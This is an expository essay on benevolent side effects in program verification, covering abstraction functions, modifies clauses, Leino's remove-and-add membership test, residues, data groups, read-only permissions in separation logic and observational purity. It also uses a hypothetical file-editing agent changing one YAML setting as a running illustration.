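# Benevolent side effects: whether an agent may change stored form while keeping meaning

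## Stored form, meaning and the idea of a benevolent side effect

A benevolent side effect is a change in how a program stores a value that doesn't change the value itself. For instance, a program might store a set of numbers as a list and reorder the list while checking whether some number is in the set. The set still contains the same numbers. Since 1972, researchers in program verification, the field of proving that programs meet their specifications, have studied when such changes are harmless and whether a promise to modify nothing forbids them. The same problem now comes up with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that open and edit files on a user's behalf.

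Suppose a user asks an agent to change one setting in a file called service.yaml and to leave the rest of the file alone. YAML is a plain-text format for settings, and this file has four lines:

```yaml
# licence limit: never above 5
version: "1.10"
country: "NO"
replicas: 5
```

The user wants to change replicas, the number of copies of the service that run at once, from 5 to 4. The agent may not change the other three lines. One of them is a comment, which somebody wrote for other people to read and which software skips when it loads the file. An agent that changes the 5 on the last line to a 4 has clearly done what the user asked.

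The agent might change the protected lines in three other ways, and in each case it could argue that the settings are still the same. It might reformat them by adding a blank line after the comment or extra spaces to line up the values. It might rewrite them equivalently by putting country before version or replacing double quotation marks with single ones. Or it might migrate them to a new schema, which is a different structure of names and nesting. For example, it could move version and country under a new heading called release and rename country to market. A program that looks for country under its old name will then not find it, so somebody has to change the program as well.

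### Concrete state and abstract value

The concrete state is what a computer actually stores: the bytes of a file, or the fields of an object in memory. The abstract value is what the concrete state stands for. If a program stores a set of numbers as a list, then [1,2,3] and [3,1,2] are two different concrete states, but both stand for the set {1,2,3}, because a set has no order. The mapping from concrete state to abstract value is the abstraction function, AF for short. For the list it is

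AF([x₁, …, xₙ]) = {x₁, …, xₙ}.

*Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2024), a reading for MIT's course on software construction, works through a similar case, a set of characters that a program keeps in a string. Every abstract value needs at least one concrete state that maps to it, or the program could not represent it. Many concrete states may map to the same value, which makes benevolent side effects possible. Some concrete states map to nothing, because the programmer has ruled them out.

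The representation invariant is a rule that returns true for legal concrete states and false for illegal ones. For the list, a programmer might choose the rule "no number appears twice", so that [1,2,3] passes and [1,2,1] fails. Such a rule is needed because of how the operations work. In the University of Washington's *abstraction functions and rep invariants*, another course text, the operation that removes a character from a set deletes only the first occurrence it finds. If removal worked the same way for the list, removing 1 from [1,2,1] would leave [2,1], which still contains a 1. The abstraction function can handle duplicates, since it maps [1,2,1] to {1,2}, but removal relies on the invariant to rule them out.

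The choice of storage does not determine the abstraction function or the invariant. The MIT reading gives a second invariant for the same string of characters. This one allows duplicates but requires sorted order, so that the program can find a character by binary search instead of scanning the whole string. If the list of numbers also had to be sorted, [3,1,2] would be an illegal state, and an operation that turned [1,2,3] into [3,1,2] would be a bug. The abstraction function can vary too. The string "acgg" stands for the set {a,c,g} if each character is an element, but for {a,b,c,g} if each pair of characters marks the ends of a range (a to c and g to g). Likewise, the bytes of service.yaml represent a group of settings only as interpreted by some program that loads them.

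An operation has a benevolent side effect when it changes a legal concrete state c to a different legal concrete state c′ and AF(c′) = AF(c). In the MIT example, a program stores a fraction as a numerator and a denominator. Arithmetic can leave the pair 2 and 4 in memory. Before displaying the fraction, the program divides both numbers by their greatest common divisor and overwrites the stored pair with 1 and 2. The type is supposed to be immutable, meaning that a fraction never changes once the program has created it. Under this definition it is still immutable, because both pairs represent one half. Arithmetic is faster this way because the program doesn't reduce a fraction until it needs to display it.

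### Hoare's paper and the origin of the phrase

The usual starting point for this way of thinking is Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*. Detlefs, Leino and Nelson (1998), in *Wrestling with rep exposure*, credit the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare with the method of data abstraction that later verification work took over. The method splits a proof into two parts. Code that uses a set can reason about sets and ignore lists altogether. The author of the set then proves, separately, that the operations on lists behave like operations on sets. Part of that proof concerns the invariant. As Leino and Nelson, in *Data abstraction and information hiding*, describe Hoare's version, the initial step has to establish it and every other operation has to preserve it. (They loosened this in their own system, because an operation such as closing a file makes an object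 unusable on purpose.)

The rest of the proof must show that if an operation takes the concrete state from c to c′, then AF(c′) is the value that the corresponding abstract operation would produce from AF(c). For example, after an operation adds 4 to {1,2,3}, the list must represent {1,2,3,4}. A lookup should leave the set unchanged, so it only has to return the correct answer and satisfy AF(c′) = AF(c). It doesn't have to satisfy c′ = c, so a lookup that rearranges the list can still be proved correct.

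This matters because functions with side effects had long made it awkward to reason about programs mathematically. In mathematics, one can write f(x) twice, or delete it, without affecting anything else. If calling f also changes the program's state, neither change is safe. *Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, 2006) describes an especially troublesome case, in which a specification itself calls a function that changes the state, so the program's meaning may depend on whether the specification is present. In the summary of his 1972 paper, Hoare claims that the work simplifies proofs and that "some new light is shed on the problem of functions with side-effects". He was modest about how much of this was new. In his acknowledgement, he describes the material as "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work, and thanks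 Doug Ross and the authors in his reference list. That list includes Robin Milner's 1971 report on simulation between programs and the manual for Simula 67, an early object-oriented language.

Hoare is also the most likely source of the phrase, but the evidence for this is thin. Barnett and colleagues cite his paper directly beside the words "benevolent side-effects", which suggests that he coined the term, though researchers often cite an old paper for an idea and use a newer name for it. Leino used the phrase in *A myth in the modular specification of programs* (1995) without crediting anyone, as if his readers already knew it. By 2007 it was common enough to serve as a keyword for a journal article, *Observational purity and encapsulation*.

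The same idea appears to have been taught as "beneficent mutation" too. *SC_Lab2和Chapter3*, a set of student notes on the 2018 MIT course, has that term (misspelt) as a heading where the 2024 reading has "Benevolent side-effects".

### Three standard cases

Barnett and colleagues discuss at length the example of an internal cache for a function f that is slow to compute. The first time a program calls f with some argument x, the function computes the answer and stores it in a private table. Every later call with the same x looks the answer up. The table grows, but a caller gets the same result whether or not x was already in it, provided that every entry is correct, which is the cache's representation invariant.

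In a second case, a program searches a list from the beginning and moves the item it finds to the front, so that popular items become quicker to find. Looking up 3 in [1,2,3] changes the list to [3,1,2], but the set it represents is still {1,2,3}.

Path compression is a technique used in union-find, a data structure that tracks which items are in the same group. Each item points to another, and the chain ends at one member that represents the group. A lookup follows the chain to its end, then redirects every item it passed to point directly to that member. This shortens later lookups without changing which group any item is in.

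In all three cases a program does a little extra writing so that later operations run faster. A person with a stopwatch could notice the change in speed, and a growing cache takes up memory. Barnett and colleagues explicitly exclude such effects, along with power consumption, and count only what other code can detect through the programming language itself. They also class writing to a log file as harmless, provided the rest of the program never reads the log. Whether a side effect is benevolent therefore depends on which code reads the result as well as on the write itself, and they build their formal test of invisibility around that dependence.

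### What a modifies clause is for

A specification of an operation has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the operation must then bring about. Leino and Nelson argue that it also needs a modifies clause, which lists what the operation may change and implies that everything else stays the same. Without one, they argue, an operation could do anything to whatever the postcondition does not mention, and the contract would be useless to the caller. For example, if the postcondition for the edit to service.yaml were only "replicas is 4", an agent could meet it by setting replicas to 4 and deleting the country line. In the user's request, "change replicas" gives the modifies clause, and "leave the rest alone" states explicitly that everything else must stay the same.

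It might seem that a longer postcondition could do the same job. In a program with exactly three variables x, y and z, the specification

requires P, modifies x, ensures Q

has the same content as

requires P, ensures Q ∧ y = y′ ∧ z = z′,

where y is the value before the operation and y′ the value after it. The trouble is that the person who writes the specification seldom knows every variable in the finished program. Other people will add variables later, in parts of the program that the author never sees. The modifies clause covers those too, because it lists the exceptions and protects the remainder without naming it. A user who says "leave the rest alone" relies on the same economy, and may never have read the rest.

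In *If I'm not pure, at least my functions are*, Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, calls the general problem framing, the problem of specifying and then verifying what a routine does not change. He argues against a special keyword for functions that change nothing, because a language that can express any frame can already express the empty one.

A modifies clause is hard to write for an operation that works through many layers. Leino and Nelson give the example of putchar, a routine in the C standard library that writes one character to the output. A complete list of what it may change would include buffers, the internal state of device drivers, hardware registers, the disk and the network. The list is long and, worse, most of the things on it are hidden from the programmer who calls putchar, as they should be. The only remedy Leino and Nelson can imagine is to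 write the clause in terms of abstract values. Then putchar modifies one thing, a sequence of bytes, and the buffers and registers are part of the sequence's concrete state. The sequence need not exist anywhere as such. Detlefs and colleagues call an abstract field fictitious because it takes up no memory when the program runs and its value comes from other fields. Leino had already concluded in 1995 that specifications of modular programs need both abstraction and modifies clauses.

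The removal operation in the University of Washington text has a clause of this kind. The operation modifies the set, and its specified effect is the old set minus one character, with no mention of the underlying string. This causes no difficulty for a removal, since nobody expects the string to stay the same. But a lookup has an empty modifies clause, and if it moves the found item to the front of a list, it changes the list but not the set. Specialists have read the empty clause in incompatible ways, and on some of those readings the lookup violates its specification.

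Inside a program, the disagreement can have no practical effect for a long time, because the language can keep other code from accessing the list. Hoare went further and required that all the variables that represent an abstraction sit in one module. (Leino and Nelson found this too strict for real libraries.) A configuration file usually has no such protection. Any program or person with permission to open service.yaml can read its bytes, including the comment, which is not part of the settings. An agent that sets replicas to 4 and drops the comment has kept version and country as they were, but the next person who wants to raise replicas to 8 will find no warning about the licence. The user asked for the rest of the file to stay unchanged, which could mean its value or its bytes.

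## Why "modifies nothing" does not settle whether hidden changes are allowed

In his 1995 note, Leino showed that an empty modifies clause, which seems to be the strongest possible guarantee about an operation's effect on the rest of a program, is ambiguous once specifications mention abstract values. He also showed that both obvious ways to resolve the ambiguity cause trouble. His example is a membership test, which checks whether a set contains some element and should be among the most harmless of operations.

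### A membership test that removes and re-adds

The note specifies a set type with four operations. Below, S is the abstract value of the set s before an operation, S′ is its value afterwards, and S \ {e} means S without the element e.

| Operation | Modifies | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| add(s, e) | S | S′ = S ∪ {e} |
| remove(s, e) | S | S′ = S \ {e} |
| size(s) | nothing | the result is the number of elements in S |
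| member(s, e) | nothing | the result is true exactly when e ∈ S |

Suppose a programmer writes member using only the other three operations, so that the code works no matter how a particular set stores its elements:

```
member(s, e):
    n := size(s)
    remove(s, e)
    if size(s) = n then
        return false
    else
        add(s, e)
        return true
```

If e is in the set, removing it makes the set smaller, so the program adds it back, and (S \ {e}) ∪ {e} = S. If e is not in the set, removing it does nothing, and S \ {e} = S. Either way, the answer is correct and the set ends with the same elements it started with.

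The proof above concerns only the abstract value, but the code must also satisfy the empty modifies clause, so the proof does not establish that the code meets its specification. The myth in Leino's title is the belief that it does. The concrete state can still change. For example, if the set keeps its elements in a list and adds new ones at the end, testing [1,2,3] for the number 1 leaves [2,3,1].

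### The strict reading

Under a strict reading, a modifies clause permits changes to the items it lists and to their concrete representation, and forbids all others. Leino calls this "downward closure" because permission to change an abstract value extends down to the variables that represent it. The clauses for add and remove list S, so these operations may change both the set and its storage. The clause for member is empty, so every variable, abstract or concrete, must have the same value after the call as before it. The remove-and-add code can't satisfy that for every possible representation.

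To show that this is more than pedantry, Leino imagines a set with two counters. The counter a goes up by one whenever add inserts an element that was not already there, and r goes up by one whenever remove takes out an element that was. The size of the set is a − r. Suppose a program has added three elements and removed none, and then tests for one of the three:

| Moment | a | r | Size (a − r) |
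|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After remove | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After add | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The size is 3 again, but both counters have changed. A verifier that accepted this code and also took the empty clause literally could prove the following statement, in which the braces contain what holds before and after the call:

{a = k and e ∈ S} found := member(s, e) {a = k}

With k = 3, this implies that a is still 3 after the call, when it is actually 4. A verification method is unsound if it can prove something that fails when the program runs, so this combination is unsound.

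Leino notes that the call to member might appear inside another of the set's own methods, where both counters, a and r, are accessible. This answers the usual objection that the counters are private, so no outside caller can read them. Suppose the set stores its elements in an array, puts each new element in slot number a, and marks a slot empty when it removes something. The elements 10, 20 and 30 are in slots 0, 1 and 2, and a is 3. Another method in the same module should add 40 if 10 is present. Its author copies a into a local variable k, calls member to look for 10 and, trusting the empty modifies clause, writes 40 to slot k and sets a to k + 1. But the lookup has just moved 10 to slot 3, so the 40 overwrites it. The set is now {20,30,40} instead of {10,20,30,40}. The program lost an element even though the lookup preserved the abstract value, because other code in the module relied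 on the concrete state.

Leino concludes that no sound method can use the strict reading and also accept this implementation of member. This doesn't refute the strict reading, because a method could keep it and reject the implementation.

### The loose reading

The alternative is to apply the modifies clause only to abstract variables. Any operation may then change any concrete variable, even if the clause doesn't list it. This makes the false statement about `a` impossible to prove, because a caller inside the module must assume that a lookup could have changed the counter.

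However, Leino shows that the same error returns if the counters are objects. Suppose a and r each refer to an object of a type called Counter, which has an abstract value, a method that increases the value and a method that reads it. The size of the set is now the value of one Counter minus the value of the other. Because the set depends on those values, add and remove may change them. But the clause for member is empty, and a Counter's value is abstract, so the loose reading protects it. A verifier can therefore prove that k = m after these three steps:

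```
k := value of counter a
found := member(s, e)
m := value of counter a
```

If e is present and the counter starts at 3, the program ends with k = 3 and m = 4. The loose reading depends on a clear distinction between abstract and concrete variables, but whether the same number is concrete or abstract depends on whether the programmer stores it as an integer or wraps it in an object.

One could patch the rule to let operations also change the state of any object that a concrete variable refers to. Leino objects that any rule of this kind makes ordinary programming too difficult, though he does not claim that every such patch is unsound. Consider a type with two fields, x and y, and a method that swaps them. A subtype (a type that extends another with its own fields and methods) adds a matrix. One of the subtype's methods computes a new matrix and then, if the determinant is zero, calls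 the inherited method to swap x and y. The matrix is a concrete variable, so under the loose reading the swap may overwrite it and waste the computation.

The swap's specification can't rule out changes to the matrix, because the matrix doesn't exist in the part of the program where the specification appears. Such changes are possible, since someone could extend the subtype further and replace the swap with a version that writes to the matrix. The programmer could compute the matrix in a temporary array and copy it over after the swap, or repeat the swapping code instead of calling the method, but Leino finds neither option attractive.

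Leino (1997), in *Specifying the modification of extended state*, uses an arcade game to examine a rule that lets a method change any variable that a subtype introduces. A monster has a method getStrength with an empty modifies clause, and a subtype, the aging monster, adds an age. To draw an aging monster, the program checks that its age is not zero, calls getStrength, and then divides the strength by the age. Under the rule, getStrength may set the age to zero, so a verifier can't rule out a division by zero. The programmer could add "the age stays the same" to the specification of getStrength, but would have to do this for every inherited method each time a subtype introduced a variable. Leino accepts that the rule is sound, but it gives up most of what a modifies clause is for.

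### Writing the permission into the specification

Leino keeps the strict reading and rejects the implementation. Lacking any reasonable and sound reading that would accept the remove-and-add code, he concludes that verifiers should treat it as illegal under the original specification. A programmer who wants to allow it can change the specification of member to

requires s is valid

modifies S

ensures the result is true exactly when e ∈ S, and S′ = S.

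Under the strict reading, "modifies S" allows changes to the set and everything that represents it, including the counters. The postcondition then requires the abstract value to stay the same. The specification can therefore list S as something that may change and still require it to stay the same, because the representation may change as long as the set has the same elements at the end.

Callers outside the module can conclude as much about S as before. A caller inside the module must now assume that `a` may have changed during the lookup, so whoever wrote the method that adds 40 could not prove it correct and would have to reread `a` after calling `member`. The same wording would work for an instruction to a file-editing agent, since a user can allow layout changes and still require the settings to stay the same.

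The new specification has a drawback that the note does not discuss. Suppose a method that compares two sets calls member and has an empty modifies clause. When member's clause was also empty, the method could pass verification. Under the new specification it fails, because the call may change the representation of a set that the method's own clause does not list. The method's author has to add the same permission, and so does the author of any method that calls it. Permission to make hidden changes therefore spreads up the chain of callers, even though the changes do not affect callers that rely only on abstract values.

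Leino and Nelson's later rules allow a second way to write the permission, at least when an abstract value depends only on fields of its own object. A specification may list a concrete field without listing the abstract value that depends on it. The operation may then change the field, but only in ways that leave the abstract value unchanged, so any such change is a benevolent side effect. But the specification has to name the field, which programmers usually want to hide from callers.

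### How a checker accounts for variables it cannot see

To enforce the strict reading, a verifier needs information about which variables represent which abstract values, but it often has access to only part of the program because the programmer has hidden the rest. Leino and Nelson introduced dependency declarations to supply this information. A declaration such as "S depends on a" states that the counter is part of the set's representation, without revealing the abstraction function. Permission to change S then includes permission to change a, but not the reverse.

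Some dependencies may still be hidden from the verifier. Leino and Nelson give the example of a procedure, outer, that is specified to modify nothing and calls another procedure, inner. The modifies clause of inner permits it to modify an abstract value v, and its postcondition guarantees that a concrete variable c stays the same. If the verifier has access only to v's dependency on c, it will deduce that v is also unchanged and that outer meets its specification. But another module might reveal that v also depends on a variable d, and that inner sets d to zero. In code with access to d, a call to outer would then visibly change it.

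Their remedy is to give each abstract value a residue, an invisible extra variable that stands for the parts of the representation hidden from the verifier. Permission to modify v includes permission to modify its residue, so the verifier must assume that inner changed the residue, and outer fails the check. Programmers never write residues and see them only in warning messages. The remove-and-add code for member fails in the same way under its original specification, because a verifier can show that S returns to its initial value but can't show that S's residue does.

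One residue for each abstract value is not enough. Jim Saxe, a colleague of Leino and Nelson, found a case in which a procedure changes a variable, calls a second procedure, and then restores the variable. Suppose an abstract value p equals c × d, with c = 2 and d = 3, so p is 6. The first procedure sets c to 0, which makes p equal to 0. It then calls the second procedure, which may change d as long as p stays the same. The second procedure adds 1 to d whenever c is 0, so d becomes 4 while p stays at 0, as required. When the first procedure restores c to 2, p becomes 8 instead of 6.

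Neither procedure had permission to change p, and the first one restored everything it had changed. Leino and Nelson still blame the first procedure, because it called other code while part of a hidden representation was disturbed. They added a residue shared by all abstract values, so that the verifier rejects such code even before it can determine that two values have a variable in common.

They proved that checking modules separately is sound, given both kinds of residue and two rules about where declarations may appear. The proof runs to more than 80 pages and covers only representations made of an object's own fields. They had no theorem for a representation spread over several objects, as when a set's counters are themselves objects, but they credit Peter Müller's 2001 thesis with a proof for programs that obey an additional type system. Their checker, which they ran on thousands of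 lines of code, did not implement the shared residue.

Data groups, which Leino proposed in his 1997 paper, are a lighter version of the same idea. A data group is a named set of variables that a modifies clause can list. In the arcade game, every moving object has coordinates x and y and a method that updates its position. The hero also has a velocity, which the same method must update, but the original clause can't list variables that a later subtype will introduce. With data groups, the clause lists a group called position, which contains the coordinates from the start. The programmer who writes the hero subtype then declares that the velocity belongs to the group too.

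A data group can permit an operation to write to a set's counters, but because the group has no value of its own, a postcondition still has to guarantee that the set keeps its elements.

### Abstract predicates and read-only permissions

Separation logic is a method for verifying programs that use pointers. An assertion describes a piece of memory and gives code permission to use it. An operation can change only memory that its precondition covers. In *Temporary Read-Only Permissions for Separation Logic*, Charguéraud and Pottier (2017) examine what it should mean for an operation to only read a data structure. The standard logic has no direct way to express this. They explained in a talk on the same work that code has either no access to a structure or full permission to read and write it.

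The main example is a hash table, which stores a dictionary of keys and values in an array. The abstract predicate HashTable(h, M) means that the table at address h represents the dictionary M, and it hides the layout of the array. A function called population counts the entries. One could specify it by requiring HashTable(h, M) before the call and guaranteeing it afterward. This specification allows changes to the array, even though it may look read-only. A function called resize, which doubles the size of the array and rearranges its contents, satisfies the same specification because the table still represents M when it finishes. Requiring an abstract predicate to hold before and after a call therefore allows benevolent side effects without any special provision.

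Charguéraud and Pottier call this kind of specification "deceptively weak" when someone intends it to mean read-only. They add a separate permission, RO, that forbids writing. Code with RO(HashTable(h, M)) can read every part of the table but can't write to it, because writing to a memory cell requires full permission for that cell, which the code can't obtain from RO. A caller with full permission can lend out read-only permission for the length of a call and recover full permission afterwards. The population function satisfies an RO specification, but resize doesn't.

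The same rules settle the case of path compression, although the paper does not discuss it. *Machine-Checked Verification of the Correctness and Amortized Complexity of an Efficient Union-Find* (Charguéraud and Pottier, 2015) shows a version of the lookup function, find, in the programming language OCaml. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, looking up 1 returns 4, the group's representative, and leaves 1, 2 and 3 all pointing directly to 4.

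Suppose the predicate UF(R) means that the structure in memory assigns representatives to items according to the function R. Then find can require UF(R) and guarantee UF(R) again, together with the result R(1) = 4, because the predicate hides the individual links. If the precondition is RO(UF(R)) instead, the proof fails at the instruction that redirects an item. It fails even for item 3, which already pointed to 4, because the function rewrites the link without checking whether it needs to. Path compression can still be verified, but not with a read-only specification. Charguéraud and Pottier proved in separation logic that their union-find library is correct and meets a bound on its running time.

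The weaker specification also loses information inside the module. In an example from Charguéraud and Pottier, a method reads the address of a hash table's array into a variable d and then calls population. If the specification guarantees only that the table still represents M, the verifier has to discard the fact that d is the array's current address, because the call might have moved the array. Discarding it would be right after a call to resize, but after population it removes a true fact that the method may need later. Leino's caller, which reads the counter a before a lookup, is in the same position. The original specification allowed that caller to prove something false, and a specification that mentions only the abstract value prevents this by letting the caller prove less. A true read-only permission lets the caller keep the fact but rules out the hidden write.

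Pottier offered both guarantees when he verified a hash-table library for OCaml. His predicate has an extra argument, s, which names the table's current concrete state without describing it. A function such as population leaves both the dictionary M and the state s unchanged. A function such as resize preserves M but may change s to a different state, s′. Callers who need only the dictionary can ignore s.

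The library's iterators, which step through a table one entry at a time, remain valid only while nobody modifies the table. A program that resizes the table halfway through loses that guarantee, even though the dictionary is the same. Here the code that depends on the concrete state is outside the module and never looks at the array directly. Read-only permissions would not help, because they end when a call returns, and the iterator keeps reading the table after that.

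There is a position between preserving the value and forbidding every write. Charguéraud and Pottier describe a logic for machine code, by Jensen and colleagues, in which "read-only" memory may change temporarily as long as its initial contents are restored by the end. Leino's membership test would break this rule because it leaves 4 in a counter that held 3, and so would a lookup that shortens a path.

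The choice between these guarantees matters in program synthesis, where a tool generates a program from its specification. If the specification is too weak, the program may not match what the user intended. For example, if a user asks for a lookup and specifies only that the set keeps its elements, a lookup that reorders the list meets the specification. But a specification that is too detailed may be harder to write than the program. In *Concise Read-Only Specifications for Better Synthesis of Programs with Pointers*, Costea, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that read-only annotations made specifications much stronger while keeping them short.

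Other researchers have attached the permission to the data, so programmers do not have to repeat it for each operation. In *Adjustable References*, Vafeiadis proposes a kind of memory cell that a program may overwrite only with a value that other code can't distinguish from the old one. His motivating examples are path compression and the caching of function results. In the programming language Rust, code that shares access to data normally can't write to it, and union-find needs an exception called interior mutability. *Using Ghost Ownership to Verify Union Find and Persistent Arrays in Rust*, presented in January 2026, extends the verification tool Creusot to handle that exception, which is difficult for such tools to support.

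A strict rule can also exclude operations that programmers rely on in specifications. JML, a specification language for Java, lets an assertion call a method only if the method has no side effects. Cok and Leavens point out that assertions often need Java's equals method, which compares two objects, and that some classes implement equals in a way that updates a hidden cache. JML's rule excludes those implementations even though they give the right answer. Cok and Leavens therefore argue for a less conservative test, building on work on observational purity, which permits a side effect if no code outside a stated boundary can detect it.

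## When a side effect is invisible to the rest of a program

Programmers want to call methods in assertions because an assertion is often about what a method returns. But if a checker evaluates assertions while the program runs, a side effect in one of them can change what the program does. Barnett and colleagues describe three policies used by existing tools. ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, banned programmer-defined functions from specifications, while JML banned only those that a tool couldn't prove free of side effects. Eiffel discouraged side effects in specifications but didn't prevent them.

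Barnett and colleagues wanted a rule that would admit benevolent side effects without that risk. They developed it around a class that caches results:

```
class C:
    private t := empty table
    invariant: t[x] = expensive(x) for every x in t

    f(x):
        if t has no entry for x:
            t[x] := expensive(x)
        return t[x]
```

Here expensive(x) stands for a slow computation. Suppose it returns x², so that f(3) returns 9 and leaves the entry 3 → 9 in the table. Other classes can't call expensive directly, so a programmer writing a condition about its results in those classes has to use f.

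### Weak purity and the cache

An expression is weakly pure if evaluating it has no effect on any object that already exists. It may create new objects, such as a string that it returns or a temporary list that it uses along the way. To put this in symbols, let h be the heap (all the objects in memory, with the contents of their fields) before the evaluation, and k the heap after it. The expression is weakly pure if, for every h from which the evaluation finishes,

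k restricted to dom h = h,

where dom h is the set of addresses that objects occupy in h.

The method `f` isn't weakly pure, because the table exists before the call and `f(3)` adds an entry to it if 3 isn't there yet. A tool that requires weak purity has to reject `f`, even though every caller gets the same answer from `f` as from `expensive`.

The names for these properties vary. David Naumann, one of Barnett's co-authors, called the same property "strongly pure" in the 2005 conference version of *Observational purity and encapsulation* and "weakly pure" in the 2007 journal version. In the Java verifier KeY, a method marked "pure" could not change the heap at all up to version 1.6.5. Since version 2.0.0, "pure" has meant weakly pure.

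### An assertion that amounts to doing nothing

If Q[f] is a condition that calls f, Barnett and colleagues require that

assert Q[f] ≅ skip,

where skip is the statement that does nothing. The symbol ≅ stands for an equivalence between statements that they still had to choose. Equivalent statements must satisfy the same specifications. The equivalence must also be a congruence, which means that swapping one statement for an equivalent one inside a larger program gives an equivalent program. Without congruence, an assertion could be harmless by itself and still alter the result of the next statement.

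If ≅ required identical heaps, a weakly pure assertion that creates a temporary object would not be equivalent to skip, because it leaves garbage behind and may change the addresses of later objects. Barnett and colleagues therefore write h ≈ h′ when two heaps differ only in garbage and addresses, and they prove that every weakly pure assertion is equivalent to skip in this sense. The proof is useful only if specifications can't express such differences. "An even number of objects exists and address 1024 is free" would distinguish the heaps, but it can't be written in JML. Naumann found a more realistic exception. If a postcondition can refer to all allocated objects, including ones the program can no longer reach, creating a temporary object may change whether the postcondition is true.

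### Why hiding the table is not enough

Let h ~C h′ mean that code outside class C can't distinguish the heaps h and h′. This relation isn't a congruence, which is a problem for the obvious way to admit f, ignoring the table. That approach counts a method as pure outside C if every call takes the program from a heap h to a heap k with h ~C k. The method f meets this definition because outside code can't read t.

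Suppose that C also has a public method leak(), which returns the number of entries in the table, and that the table starts out empty:

| Program | Value of y at the end |
|---|---|
| assert f(3) = 9; y := leak() | 1 |
| skip; y := leak() | 0 |

Outside code can't distinguish the assertion from skip until leak() runs. After that the difference is in y, which outside code can read.

The definition fails even without leak(), which exposes something private. Suppose two heaps are alike except that the table contains 3 → 9 in one and 3 → 10 in the other. Because ~C ignores the table, the heaps are indistinguishable under ~C. But after a program runs y := f(3), y is 9 in one case and 10 in the other, so by this definition the statement isn't even equivalent to itself.

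A table that contains 3 → 10 breaks the invariant, so it can't occur in a working program, but ~C doesn't take the invariant into account. Barnett and colleagues considered requiring every method of C to preserve ~C as it stands, but rejected this as impractical because no method could then make real use of the table.

### The simulation relation

They solve this by comparing heaps with a narrower relation R, which they call a C-simulation. For the caching class, h R h′ holds if h ~C h′ and every table entry in both heaps is correct. R relates a heap with an empty table to one whose table contains 3 → 9, and f(3) returns 9 in either heap. R does not relate a heap whose table contains 3 → 10 to any heap.

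The right R depends on the class. Suppose a class stores a collection in an array with gaps, and some of its operations close the gaps as a side effect. Then R would relate [5, null, 7] to [5, 7, null].

R has to be transitive and to satisfy three conditions:

1. Garbage and addresses make no difference. If h′ ≈ h, h R k and k ≈ k′, then h′ R k′.
2. Outside code can't tell related heaps apart. If h R k, then h ~C k.
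3. Every method of C preserves R. Suppose that h R h′ and that a program calls the same method with the same arguments in both heaps. If one call returns v and leaves heap k, and the other returns v′ and leaves heap k′, then v ≈ v′ and k R k′.

An expression E is observationally pure outside C if some R satisfies these conditions and

E, h → v, k implies k R h,

where the arrow means that evaluating E in heap h gives the value v and leaves the heap k. In words, the evaluation may change the heap, but only to one that R relates to the original. Every weakly pure expression qualifies, with ≈ as the relation.

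Barnett and colleagues then prove that in any class other than C, a program that contains an observationally pure assertion is equivalent under ~C to the same program with the assertion replaced by skip. The proof relies mainly on the third condition. By a standard result about encapsulation, if every method of C preserves R, then so does every other statement in the program, which makes R a congruence. The second condition extends the result to ~C.

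Adding leak() to the class means f is no longer observationally pure, even though f's code is unchanged. Since f(3) can turn an empty table into a table with one entry, R has to relate those two heaps. But leak() returns 0 in one and 1 in the other, which violates the third condition, so no choice of R works. Checking observational purity therefore requires the code of the whole class, while checking weak purity requires only the code of the method and any methods that override it.

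The guarantee is also limited to code outside the class. Code inside C can read t, so a call to f can affect that code, just as the caller in Leino's note lost an element because it relied on a counter staying the same during a lookup.

### Checking purity as information flow

Defining R and proving that every method preserves it is a lot of work for a programmer. Barnett and colleagues replace most of this work with information-flow analysis, a technique from computer security that checks that a program's public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs, such as a password. They treat the contents of the cache as the secret.

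The programmer marks the table t as secret and the method f as observationally pure. Everything else is open by default. The analysis then compares heaps that differ only in their secret fields. When a method runs on two such heaps, the resulting heaps must also differ only in their secret fields. Security researchers call this property noninterference, and their tools already check it. The tools can also check that f writes to no open fields, because they need that check for branches that depend on a secret.

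The standard rule for assignments is that

y := E is secure if y is secret or E is open.

A return statement counts as an assignment to an open variable called result. The method f returns t[x], which is secret because the table is secret, so the standard rule rejects f. The rule also rejects all the paper's other examples, since a cache is useless if a method can't return what is in it.

They therefore add a rule for assigning a secret value to an open variable:

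If E′ is open, then "assert E = E′; y := E" is secure.

For f, the programmer writes

```
assert t[x] = expensive(x)
return t[x]
```

A theorem prover has to show that the assertion always holds, which here follows directly from the class invariant. The method may then return the secret value, because a caller learns nothing from it that expensive(x) would not have revealed. The rule also handles the table that contains 3 → 10, because the assertion fails there and the program never returns the 10. The rule releases no secret information, unlike security researchers' rules for declassification, which release a secret on purpose.

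The analysis rejects leak() because the number of entries is secret and the result is open. To make the method pass, the programmer would have to find an open expression that always equals the number of entries, and there is unlikely to be one.

A method can also reveal the cache without returning anything from it. Barnett and colleagues give this example:

```
problem(x):
    if t has an entry for x:
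        throw an exception
    return f(x)
```

Whenever problem(3) returns, it returns 9, as its specification requires, but it returns only if the cache has no entry for 3. Suppose a program contains the assertion f(3) = 9 followed by a call to problem(3). If assertion checks are on, the assertion adds an entry for 3 and the call throws an exception, but if checks are off and the cache is empty, the call returns 9.

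The information leaks through the choice of branch. When a condition depends on a secret, the analysis therefore forbids either branch from writing to open variables, returning or throwing an exception. It correctly rejects `problem`. The condition in `f` is also secret, but the code that depends on it writes only to the table, and the return statement comes after the two branches join.

### Comparison with a method that has no cache

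Naumann reports that critics called an early workshop version of this definition "ad hoc and obscure". His own theory starts from the older question of whether two implementations of a class behave the same way for outside code.

Naumann's example is a class D that stores a factor f and multiplies other numbers by it. The method pureProd(n) computes f × n and returns the answer in a new object. It is weakly pure because it doesn't change any existing fields. The method memoProd(n) does the same but also stores the last n in a field called arg and the last product in a field called farg, so it isn't weakly pure. However, no code outside D can distinguish the two methods. Naumann proves that a method is observationally pure if a weakly pure method simulates it, provided that the weakly pure method finishes whenever the original does.

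Without the proviso, one could use an endless loop to certify any method. A method that never finishes leaves no final state, so it counts as weakly pure, and in a theory that compares only finished runs it is equivalent to every other method.

The other methods in the class must also keep the side effect invisible. D's set method changes the factor and resets arg to 0 to mark the remembered product as out of date. Suppose the factor is 2 and a program has just computed memoProd(10) = 20. If set changed the factor to 3 but left arg alone, the next call to memoProd(10) would return 20 instead of 30.

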